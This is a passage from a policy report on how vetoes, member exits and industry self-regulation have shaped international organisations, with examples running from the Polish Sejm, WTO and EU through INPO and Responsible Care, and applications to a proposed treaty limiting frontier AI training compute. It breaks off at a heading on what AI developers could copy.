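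Reformers avoided the veto by calling a "confederated" Sejm, a session that decided by majority. In the 1760s they introduced majority voting on most economic and tax matters, and in 1791 a confederated Sejm abolished the veto. But the Commonwealth had already lost territory to its neighbours in 1772. Russia and Prussia forced it to undo the reform in 1793, and the state ceased to exist two years later. While the veto paralysed the Sejm, local assemblies and powerful landowners had taken over much of the work of government, and the central treasury collected less than it had in the sixteenth century.

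Some scholars defend the veto. *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic*, by Dalibor Roháč (2008), argues that the veto's main effect was to secure religious freedom and domestic peace while much of Europe fought over religion. In *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, Li, Roland and Xie argue on theoretical grounds that groups in a deeply divided society may fight to control a government that has the power to persecute, and that only an individual veto against persecution removes that risk. The University of Oxford's *When is a Parliament not a Parliament?* adds that governing was the king's task, not the Sejm's, so judging the Sejm as a failed version of the British parliament is misleading.

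These are good reasons for a veto over persecution, but not for one that could also cancel taxes and military reforms. The king could not raise new taxes without the Sejm, so its paralysis weakened him too.

### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 member states and negotiates arms control treaties by consensus. It produced the 1992 treaty banning chemical weapons, then spent more than two years on a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. In 1996 India blocked the final text. The conference has not completed a treaty since.

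Members of the Conference on Disarmament agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, but the talks have never got properly under way. Pakistan has been the most persistent opponent, because a ban that covered only future production would preserve India's larger stockpile. The Conference's consensus rule also covers procedure, so one government can block the annual programme of work before substantive talks begin.

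Governments that wanted agreements turned to forums where no single state had a veto. Australia took the nuclear test ban treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Willing states negotiated separate bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In 2017, a UN conference voted 122 to 1 to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

Moving the negotiations to another forum removed the veto over the text but could not make reluctant states join. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty. The test ban cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and three of them, India, Pakistan and North Korea, have not even signed. Its drafters included this condition because a test ban without the states most able to test would have achieved little, but it gave each of the 44 another veto, over the treaty's entry into force.

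### The WTO Appellate Body

The World Trade Organization (WTO) no longer lets a losing country block a ruling, but its members kept a veto over the appointment of judges. Each appointment to the seven-member Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, needed consensus.

The United States opposed the reappointment of one judge to the WTO's Appellate Body in 2016 and blocked all new appointments from 2017. Each appeal required three judges, but in December 2019 only one was left. Her term ended in November 2020, and all seven seats have been empty since. By the middle of 2025, a group of 130 WTO members had proposed more than eighty times to fill the seats, and the United States had refused each time.

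The vacancies have in effect restored the veto that losing countries once had. A government that loses a case can appeal, and the ruling cannot take effect while the appeal is pending, but there are no judges to hear it. Indonesia appealed in 2022 after losing to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore, and the United States appealed in 2023 after losing cases over its steel tariffs.

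American officials of both parties had complained for years that the judges were creating obligations that governments had never accepted. Tsebelis's theory helps explain the conflict. He expects judges to make law when a political system cannot change it. WTO negotiations, which also worked by consensus, had largely stalled, so it was hard for members to clarify an ambiguous rule or correct an interpretation they disliked. Blocking appointments was one of the few ways a dissatisfied member could exert pressure.

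Some trade lawyers proposed appointing judges by majority vote. WTO members never tried it, presumably because it could have led the United States to leave. Instead, the European Union, China and others set up their own appeal arrangement in 2020. By mid-2025 it covered 57 of the WTO's 166 members, counting each EU country separately. Its arbitrators can settle appeals only between participants, and the United States, India and Indonesia had not joined. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate against countries that block a ruling by appealing to the empty court. This may deter them, but it also makes the EU less dependent on the WTO, whose rulings it wants to uphold.

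### Voting in the European Union

In 1965 the French president Charles de Gaulle withdrew his ministers from meetings of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. He objected to plans for its finances and to the wider use of majority voting due to begin in 1966. The Luxembourg compromise brought France back in January 1966. The six governments agreed to seek a solution acceptable to all when a member's very important interests were at stake, and France insisted that talks must then continue until everyone agreed. The treaty still allowed majority votes, but governments rarely held them on contested matters, and this informal veto slowed decisions for about two decades.

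The Single European Act of 1986 expanded the use of majority voting to complete a common market. In 1988, Scharpf expected this to make little difference because governments shared an interest in protecting one another's vetoes. Tsebelis reports that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and that Europe completed the single market within five years.

Scharpf was too pessimistic about whether governments would give up vetoes. All twelve agreed to do so, probably because each expected to gain from the larger market and because the package still required unanimity on the most sensitive subjects. His theory better explains the vetoes that remain. Most EU laws now need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population, but each government still has a veto over taxation, most foreign and defence policy, new members, the long-term budget and treaty changes. The treaties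 let leaders move some of these subjects to majority voting, but only by a unanimous decision.

Governments have found several ways around these vetoes. An EU member can abstain on a foreign policy decision and declare that it will not apply the decision, while accepting that it commits the EU. In December 2023, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room so that the other 26 leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine.

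A group of at least nine EU members can also go ahead without the rest, as some did to create a common patent and a European public prosecutor. The drawback is that EU law then differs between countries. Spain stayed out of the common patent, so an inventor who wants protection there must obtain it separately.

Unanimity can also endanger a policy that most members want to keep. The EU has had to renew its economic sanctions on Russia every six months, so any government could end them by blocking a renewal. In December 2025 the EU used an emergency economic clause, which requires only a qualified majority, to keep Russia's central bank assets frozen without regular renewals. This protected the freeze from a Hungarian veto, but Orbán called it unlawful. Such methods can damage an organisation's authority if members come to think the majority will reinterpret the rules whenever a veto is inconvenient.

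### Whether members carry out consensus decisions

Defenders of consensus argue that members are more likely to carry out decisions they have accepted. This matters most in a voluntary body, where an outvoted member can ignore the result. In September 2015 EU ministers outvoted the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia on a plan to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers. Hungary took in nobody under the EU's relocation scheme, and the Czech Republic took in twelve people. In 2020, after the scheme had expired, the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary, the Czech Republic and Poland had broken the law. An organisation without a court would have had even less influence over them.

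As with treaties, high compliance with consensus decisions is weaker evidence, because a body in which every member has a veto tends to adopt only decisions that its most reluctant member finds easy to follow. A better test would compare equally demanding decisions made under different voting rules, but these are hard to find because governments tend to keep their vetoes over the subjects they expect to be hardest.

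Consensus may work best when members can fall back on a vote. Scharpf suspected that power-sharing democracies depend partly on this fallback, since a stubborn minority knows that the majority could still outvote it. EU governments pass most laws without opposition, even where a majority would be enough. An AI forum could seek consensus for a fixed period and then vote if members still disagree. But the prospect of a vote would pressure a frontier developer only if leaving the forum would be worse for it than accepting the result.

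## How members leave and organisations die

Many members that keep losing arguments leave. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits from international organisations since 1914. Few of these exits destroyed the organisation, and most organisations that died had not lost a member first.

### How often organisations die

Political scientists usually count a body as an intergovernmental organisation only if it has at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings. Of 561 such organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015, after an average of 23 years. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) reports a similar total from another widely used dataset, with 200 deaths among 534 organisations.

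Of the 218 organisations that died, governments replaced 61 with a successor and merged 40 into other organisations, so nearly half passed on some of their work. Governments formally dissolved another 58, and 48 faded away, which the dataset records only after ten years without activity.

Deaths of international organisations cluster around wars and political upheavals. About 29% of existing organisations died in the 1940s, 5% in the 1980s, and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds in *What kills international organisations?* that outside shocks are a leading immediate cause of death.

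Global organisations survived better than regional ones, and those with many members survived better than those with few. Technical and scientific bodies were also relatively likely to survive. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, survived both world wars. Security organisations had the highest death rate, although the difference is statistically clear only if organisations that were replaced or merged count as survivors.

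A new AI security body with a handful of members would share several features with organisations that die early. But admitting more members might not help it last, because successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them. The figures leave out company forums, joint pledges and summits with no secretariat, so they apply only loosely to most AI bodies.

Survival can also mean very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified 70 economic organisations year by year between 1948 and 2013:

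- An organisation was alive if it met at least once in the year and its members traded with one another at least as much as their wealth, distance and historical ties predicted.
- It was a "zombie" if it remained active but its members traded less than predicted.
- It was dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* did not list it or called it inactive.

Across all years, about 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. Many of the zombies had stalled or hollowed out, in the terms used earlier. Some recovered. For example, the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organisation, met in full in 2012 for the first time in eighteen years.

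Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats could act independently and were in cities where people wanted to work. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department gave its staff there. Hardship pay is an indirect measure of staff quality, and trade can fall short for reasons that no secretariat controls. Her newer framework compares an organisation's current meetings and activities with its past ones, which would be easier to apply to AI bodies.

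### What happens after a member leaves

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. They counted 136 deaths, excluding organisations that another body replaced or absorbed. Only 7% of the deaths came after a withdrawal. An average exit did not measurably raise the risk of death in the following year. Several exits at once did not either, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect.

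Who left mattered more. After a founding member withdrew, the estimated risk of death was about five times as high, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 20 times. But of the 51 organisations that lost an economically powerful member, only five died. The estimated risk in the year after such an exit is practically zero, probably because no organisation in the sample died in those years. This is weak evidence that losing a powerful member helps an organisation survive.

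Exits can also be a result of decline. The International Tin Council existed to support the price of tin. The United States and Brazil left in 1982, when new technology was already reducing demand and producers outside the council were adding to supply. The council lost control of the price in 1985 and ended in 1990. It might have failed even if both countries had stayed.

Other organisations adapted when members left. The UN Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget and cut its staff after the United States announced in 1995 that it would leave. Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms that followed, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money.

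States leave mainly when their preferences move away from those of the other members, or when other states have left. In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that exit is also a way to negotiate change, and in about 40% of cases the state later returns. They find that after a state leaves, other states become less likely to sign treaties with it, and its chances of election to the UN Security Council fall. The average material loss is small, partly because states tend to leave when doing so would cause them little material harm.

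### The exit clause as a bargain

An exit clause sets out when a member may leave and how much notice it must give. Without one, international law normally lets a state leave a treaty only if all the parties agree, if they intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

A cautious government may be more willing to join an agreement if it can leave easily. Suppose a one-year limit on AI training is worth 3 units to a government if no rival outside the agreement starts to catch up. There is a 20% chance that a rival starts to catch up on the first day, in which case the government would lose 15 units by obeying the limit all year. Without an exit clause, it expects to lose 0.6 units by joining (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 15), so it stays out. If it can leave after four months' notice, the possible loss falls to 5 units, and it expects to gain 1.4 (0.8 × 3 − 0.2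 × 5).

The option to leave can also make stricter commitments acceptable. If the government stood to gain 4 units from a stricter limit in the good case and lose 30 in the bad one, it would still join with a four-month notice period for leaving. It would refuse if the notice period were longer than about 6.4 months, compared with 9.6 months for the milder limit.

A member that can leave easily can also demand concessions. When the United States considered leaving the International Coffee Organization in 1986, observers doubted that export quotas could work without a country that took a quarter of the world's coffee imports. A body that depends this heavily on one member may avoid asking much of it, even if that member never mentions leaving.

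Notice periods limit this power by giving the other members time to negotiate or prepare. Their length varies widely, as do the reasons a member must give for leaving.

| Agreement | Notice | Must the leaver cite extraordinary events? | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Yes | Nobody |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Yes | North Korea, though others dispute it |
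| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | Yes | United States, which ended the treaty |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | No | United States, twice |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, expiring no earlier than the end of 1936 | No | Japan, which ended the treaty for everyone |

### How an agreement to limit AI might end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap on the computing power used to train a model. He assumes that NATO members and China sign, while some weaker countries stay out. He worries that one of these outsiders could obtain enough chips to train a model at the cap and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so he recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. A signatory could then leave before the outsider caught up.

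A four-month notice period is fairly short compared with those in other treaties. Finke calculates that it falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010.

Four months' notice protects a departing member better than the remaining ones. A signatory would probably keep large data centres for running existing models, and could use the notice period to prepare a new training run. The others would at least have warning, so they would not have to discover a secret programme as in Gan's model, but they would still need to be able to restart their own training within four months. Finke himself would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

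Finke also surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. Some had a fixed term, but none set criteria for ending the treaty itself, such as evidence that the danger had passed. Their rules on ending mostly dealt with members that wanted to leave early. The lack of such criteria matters more for AI, because a permanent limit would give up benefits that might one day be safe to pursue.

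Good criteria for ending a limit on AI are hard to write. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but AI may still be unsafe by then, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is only weak evidence that more powerful models would be safe, and somebody who wanted to prolong the limit could cause an accident deliberately. A panel of experts might judge the danger better, but governments may not accept its view.

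Finke therefore proposes to postpone the question. The limit would apply for five years, while a new organisation drafted the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. The delay would give members time to learn, but a member that wanted the limit to end could refuse both the conditions and the extension.

### The League of Nations

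The United States never joined the League of Nations, which was founded in 1920 to prevent another world war, because the US Senate refused to ratify its founding treaty, the Covenant. Most League decisions needed unanimity. The Covenant required members to cut off trade with a state that went to war in breach of it, but in 1921 they agreed that each government would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred.

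Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931. The following month the Council of the League of Nations voted 13 to 1 for Japanese troops to withdraw, but the resolution had no legal force because Japan voted against it. In February 1933 the Assembly condemned Japan under a procedure that did not count the votes of the parties to a dispute. Japan kept Manchuria and gave notice the next month that it would leave the League. Germany gave notice in October.

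The Covenant required two years' notice, which did little to restrain either country. In March 1935, with seven months of its notice period left, Germany reintroduced conscription in breach of the Treaty of Versailles.

Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 was the League of Nations' main test of sanctions. Most members restricted trade with Italy but still allowed oil sales, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany, and American companies could have supplied oil anyway. Members lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had conquered Ethiopia. Italy left the League in December 1937, and several Latin American countries withdrew around the same time.

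von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that the League had 58 members at its peak and 23 when it dissolved in 1946. The departures made its central task hopeless, because it could not organise collective security without the powers most likely to start a war. But it had already failed to restrain Japan and Italy while they were members. Its more technical work lasted longer. The International Labour Organization, founded alongside the League, became a UN agency and still exists.

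### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol required Canada to keep its average greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012 at 6% below their 1990 level. By 2011 emissions were far above that target, and the government said that buying enough emission credits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. In December 2011 Canada gave the required year's notice of withdrawal, which took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the period ended.

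Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30%. Canada avoided this by leaving. An exit clause can therefore let members escape a punishment by leaving before it applies.

No other country left the protocol, so counting withdrawals alone would miss most of its decline. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties but did not accept targets for 2013–2020. The countries that did accept them, mainly in Europe, produced only about 15% of world emissions.

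The 2015 Paris Agreement made targets easier to accept by letting each country set its own. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. No other government has left. Weak obligations help explain this, because a country that dislikes its target can set an easier one or submit it late. Finke notes that only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted their new climate plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

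### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985. In March 1993, after international inspectors asked to visit two suspected nuclear waste sites, it announced that it would leave. The United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended.

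A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme but broke down in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced for the second time that it was withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had suspended its first notice, given in 1993, one day before the withdrawal took effect, and it claimed that this notice still counted, so only one more day was necessary. The treaty requires a member to explain the extraordinary events that justify leaving, but does not say who decides whether the explanation is good enough. The UN Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then a nuclear bomb.

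Some governments still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This gives them a legal argument against North Korea, but it has not removed the weapons. The treaty's notice period left time to negotiate in 1993 and almost none in 2003, partly because nobody had closed the loophole that let North Korea suspend its notice and later claim that the period had almost run out.

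No other member has left. Most governments still benefited from their neighbours' restraint, and many had no wish for nuclear weapons. South Korea and Japan were the most exposed, but both had American military protection, which reduced their need to build their own in response.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count twelve international organisations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011. None died, and the United States later rejoined six.

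The recent withdrawals are on a different scale. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered withdrawals from the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization (WHO). The next month he ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). In July the administration announced a third US withdrawal from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency.

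The official list followed in a White House memorandum of 7 January 2026. It named 66 bodies, 31 in the UN system and 35 outside it. They included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's population fund and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. For the UN bodies, withdrawal meant ending participation or funding as far as the law allowed, since several are offices or funds that a state cannot formally leave.

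The list also included the 1992 UN climate convention. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin both. That could take longer than rejoining the Paris Agreement did in 2021, because lawyers disagree about whether the Senate would have to approve the convention again.

The WHO's response to the American withdrawal shows that an organisation can adapt and still shrink. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but Congress approved American membership in 1948 on the condition that the country could leave with a year's notice. During the notice year, the remaining members agreed to pay 20% more in fees and adopted a new pandemic agreement. The organisation also cut its planned budget for 2026–2027 by about a fifth. Argentina announced that it would leave too, but there was no general exodus.

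The survival statistics may be a poor guide to these withdrawals. They mostly cover states leaving one organisation at a time, whereas European governments and other donors now have to decide which of dozens of budgets to replace. A dataset that records only whether organisations survive would also not show when one kept its members but cut most of its programmes.

### When one exit leads to others

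The remaining members will usually carry on if they still gain more from the smaller group than they give up by belonging to it. In the six-laboratory example, three could leave before restraint stopped being worthwhile for the rest, but in the weakest-link version a single departure was enough.

A member's departure defeats an organisation's purpose if the remaining members cannot achieve it alone. The International Bauxite Association, a group of countries producing the ore used to make aluminium, tried to coordinate its members' policies. Australia, which produced about 30% of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave. The association lost money and market power, and it ceased to exist in 1997. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, each navy's limit made sense only if its rivals had limits too, so the text allowed one member's withdrawal to end the treaty for everyone. Japan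 gave notice in 1934, and the whole treaty was due to end two years later.

Other absences only weaken the organisation. The WHO can still track diseases without American money, though it tracks fewer of them and does so less well. Emission cuts elsewhere still reduce warming even if the United States does nothing. The remaining members may even agree more easily if the member that left had been blocking them.

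Remaining members also learn from how a departure turns out. If the leaver keeps most of the benefits of membership, others may try the same. Britain's exit from the European Union was long and costly, and the remaining governments refused to let it keep the advantages of membership on easier terms. Support for the EU rose in other member countries, and none has left since.

The effect of a member leaving an AI governance body depends on what the members do together. If a frontier developer left a forum that shares accident reports, the other companies would lose its reports but could still learn from one another. If it left an agreement to slow down AI development, its rivals would have to consider whether they could stay without falling too far behind.

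## What happened when other industries policed themselves

Companies have also set up bodies to police their own industries, usually after a disaster. Researchers have enough data on some of these bodies to compare members with non-members, which is harder to do with treaties.

### Why rivals regulate themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also damaged chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls showing that only people living within a few miles of a chemical plant distinguished one company from another.

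The companies shared a reputation, so each had a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, but each could also free ride on the others' precautions. Large companies have more reason to protect the industry's reputation, much as Holland had more reason than the smaller Dutch provinces to pay for their common defence.

Companies also regulate themselves to avoid stricter laws. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash (2002) found that only about seven of the thousands of American trade associations had environmental codes. Most of the seven represented industries such as chemicals, oil and paper, which sell mainly to other companies, so the public heard about their accidents but seldom noticed the benefits of their products. Drug makers had no such code, although Nash cites an estimate that drug side effects killed more than 100,000 Americans a year. The public trusted drug makers more, so the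 companies had less need for a code. Public hostility seems to explain which industries adopted codes better than the danger they posed.

An industry can sometimes repair its reputation without becoming safer. King and Lenox compare chemical companies with fishermen, who will run out of fish unless they limit their catch. A chemical trade association can try to improve public opinion instead of safety.

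### Labels and the companies that want them

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, treat voluntary programmes as clubs. Members pay for something that benefits the public, such as cleaner air, and in return get a label that other companies cannot use. Customers, neighbours and regulators cannot see most of what happens inside a factory, so the label helps them decide whom to trust. The label has to be worth at least what it costs to earn, and it loses value if every company has one.

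Companies with poor records may want the label most, because it makes them look like everyone else. Economists call this adverse selection. Members may also stop making an effort once they have the label, a problem known as moral hazard.

Suppose a label is worth $10 to a company if outsiders believe all members follow the rules, and following them costs $4. Without inspections, a member gains $6 by complying and $10 by ignoring the rules. If auditors take the label away from violators they catch, complying is more profitable when they catch more than 40% of them. But if outsiders learn that many members cheat, the label may be worth only $5, and auditors then need to catch more than 80%. Once the label is worth less than $4, even perfect audits can't make compliance worthwhile unless violators also lose something else.

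Strict rules protect the credibility of a voluntary program's label but discourage companies from joining. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash see this tension in all such programs.

Potoski and Prakash tested their theory on ISO 14001, an international standard for how companies manage their environmental effects. Setting up the required management system and paying for an outside audit cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per site. Roughly 4% of about 3,700 American sites subject to clean air rules had joined. Potoski and Prakash estimate that joining reduced the time a site spent violating those rules by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

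The simple averages were much closer, at 11.4% of the time for certified sites and 12.5% for the rest. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on how well the statistical model adjusts for which sites chose to join. Managers and regulators repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that outside audits helped prevent deliberate shirking. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would still work if the law were weaker.

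### Responsible Care

The main American chemical trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s and required all its members to take part. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices, such as preparing for emergencies and reducing waste, but each company chose its own targets. Each year the company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association.

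King and Lenox examined whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the factories.

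King and Lenox weighted each chemical's emissions by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each factory's weighted emissions with what they would expect from its size and type of product.

The members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, as adverse selection predicts, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly. A stricter test, which relied on companies that joined late or left early, found no significant difference. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme failed to speed up members' progress than that it slowed it down.

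The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. The association could still have pointed to its members' progress and called the programme a success.

The codes covered more than emissions, and members may have appeared to pollute more partly because they reported more carefully. Economists who followed chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that members' plants polluted about 16% more than similar plants but had fewer accidents. Depending on the method, they estimated that the programme prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants. These results are compatible because an explosion damages a company's own property and its location is obvious,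 while emissions are easier to overlook.

Responsible Care also changed how members treated their business partners. Nash describes interviews at 16 companies. Some had done little more than write down their existing practices, but all 16 had begun to check how safely their carriers handled chemicals, and they demanded more of their distributors.

Chemical distributors wanted to avoid a different inspection from every supplier, so their association introduced a single compulsory audit by an outside firm. The association expelled three companies for refusing a review in 1995, and nine more for the same reason after it began on-site audits in the late 1990s. Its approval was valuable because a distributor that chemical makers did not trust could lose its suppliers. Nash found no studies of whether the stricter system improved safety.

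### Outside certification

By 2002 the law required much of what Responsible Care asked of its members. The trade magazine Quality Digest reports that only 25% of the programme still went beyond legal requirements, compared with 87% in 1988. Also in 2002, the association announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

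In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King writes that a government report credited his research with helping the programme fulfil its promise. Later evidence is less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

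The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals but did not require it to reach a particular level of emissions, so a company could pass without polluting less. Certification also had less to add because laws had become stricter. It could still have had a benefit too small to detect in the data. But the American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry* presents the audits as a reason to trust the programme, and the research gives that claim little support.

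ISO 14001 auditors also check management systems, so Potoski and Prakash's more favourable result is puzzling. The explanation may be that they measured whether sites obeyed the law. A better management system may help a company avoid breaches without giving it a reason to cut emissions that the law allows.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A panel set up by President Carter had recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

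The companies feared that another serious accident anywhere could lead the government to close all their plants. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), took his title from this shared danger, and the book describes the industry's self-regulation as a success. INPO uses several kinds of pressure:

- **Inspections.** Teams that include experienced staff from other plants visit each site about every two years. They watch people work, as well as reading procedures.
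- **Grades.** INPO gives each plant a numerical grade, which it keeps from the public. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an annual closed meeting at which chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst.
- **Insurance.** James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the ways it holds operators to account. Devanney, a blogger who strongly prefers INPO to the government regulator, claims that a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.
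- **Government regulation.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a plant to close. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shared its own assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases.

Devanney also argues that the companies founded INPO because of insurance, but fear of closure is a more likely explanation. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, makes all reactor operators contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. In 1979 that contribution was capped at $5 million per reactor, far less than a long shutdown would have cost.

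Peer pressure had little effect on the management of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania until the regulator stepped in. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own oversight body, criticised the plant's management repeatedly in the 1980s, but the owner could ignore its advice. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left the following year.

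INPO's effect on safety across the industry is harder to measure. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, which suggests that operators had far fewer breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. However, every nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Later, stronger companies bought badly run plants, and competitive electricity markets rewarded owners that kept their reactors running.

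The economists Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, partly credit INPO's close monitoring and strong incentives for the nuclear industry's relative success. King and Lenox give more credit to the regulator behind INPO. Their explanation fits Peach Bottom better, although the NRC had only limited knowledge of daily operations and probably benefited from what INPO knew. The effect of insurance is the most uncertain, because the evidence comes mainly from people who already admired INPO.

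A regulator and an industry inspectorate together did not prevent every serious failure. In 2001 NRC staff worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency order to close it. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* reports that senior officials did not issue the order, partly to protect the plant's finances. A few months later, workers found a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel. INPO's reviews had not prevented the damage either.

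After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told reporters that a new body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. The oil industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety the following year, but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. INPO does not lobby, a point stressed in slides published by the Washington think tank CSIS, so it has less reason to put the industry's image ahead of safety.

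### The European code on disinformation

In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had pressed the industry to write the code and said it might propose laws if the results were poor. The signatories promised to act against fake accounts, make political advertising more transparent and help researchers study disinformation. They chose which commitments applied to them and reported on their own progress. In 2020 the Commission complained that companies applied the code inconsistently and lacked common definitions.

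A stronger version of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories and 44 commitments. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, and the company left the code in May 2023. It faced no penalty for leaving, but it was still subject to the Digital Services Act, which the EU had already passed. From August 2023, this law required the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, with fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

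In February 2025 the Commission endorsed the code as an official code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, effective that July. Platforms can still refuse to sign, but the law requires the largest platforms to undergo outside audits, which now cover any commitments they have made under the code. A refusal without a good explanation can also count against a company when the Commission investigates whether it has broken the law.

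Some companies withdrew promises before the change took effect. Google, for example, declined the commitments on fact-checking. Companies had accepted the code as a voluntary text, but found it less attractive once auditors were going to examine how they carried it out. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that members avoid making promises they expect to be hard to keep.

The Digital Services Act still applied to a company after it left the voluntary code. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the Act for a misleading verification badge and for failing to provide proper access to advertising records and research data. The code had also covered advertising transparency and access for researchers. The fine does not show that either the code or the Act reduced disinformation, which is hard to measure because the platforms control most of the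 data.

### What AI developers could copy

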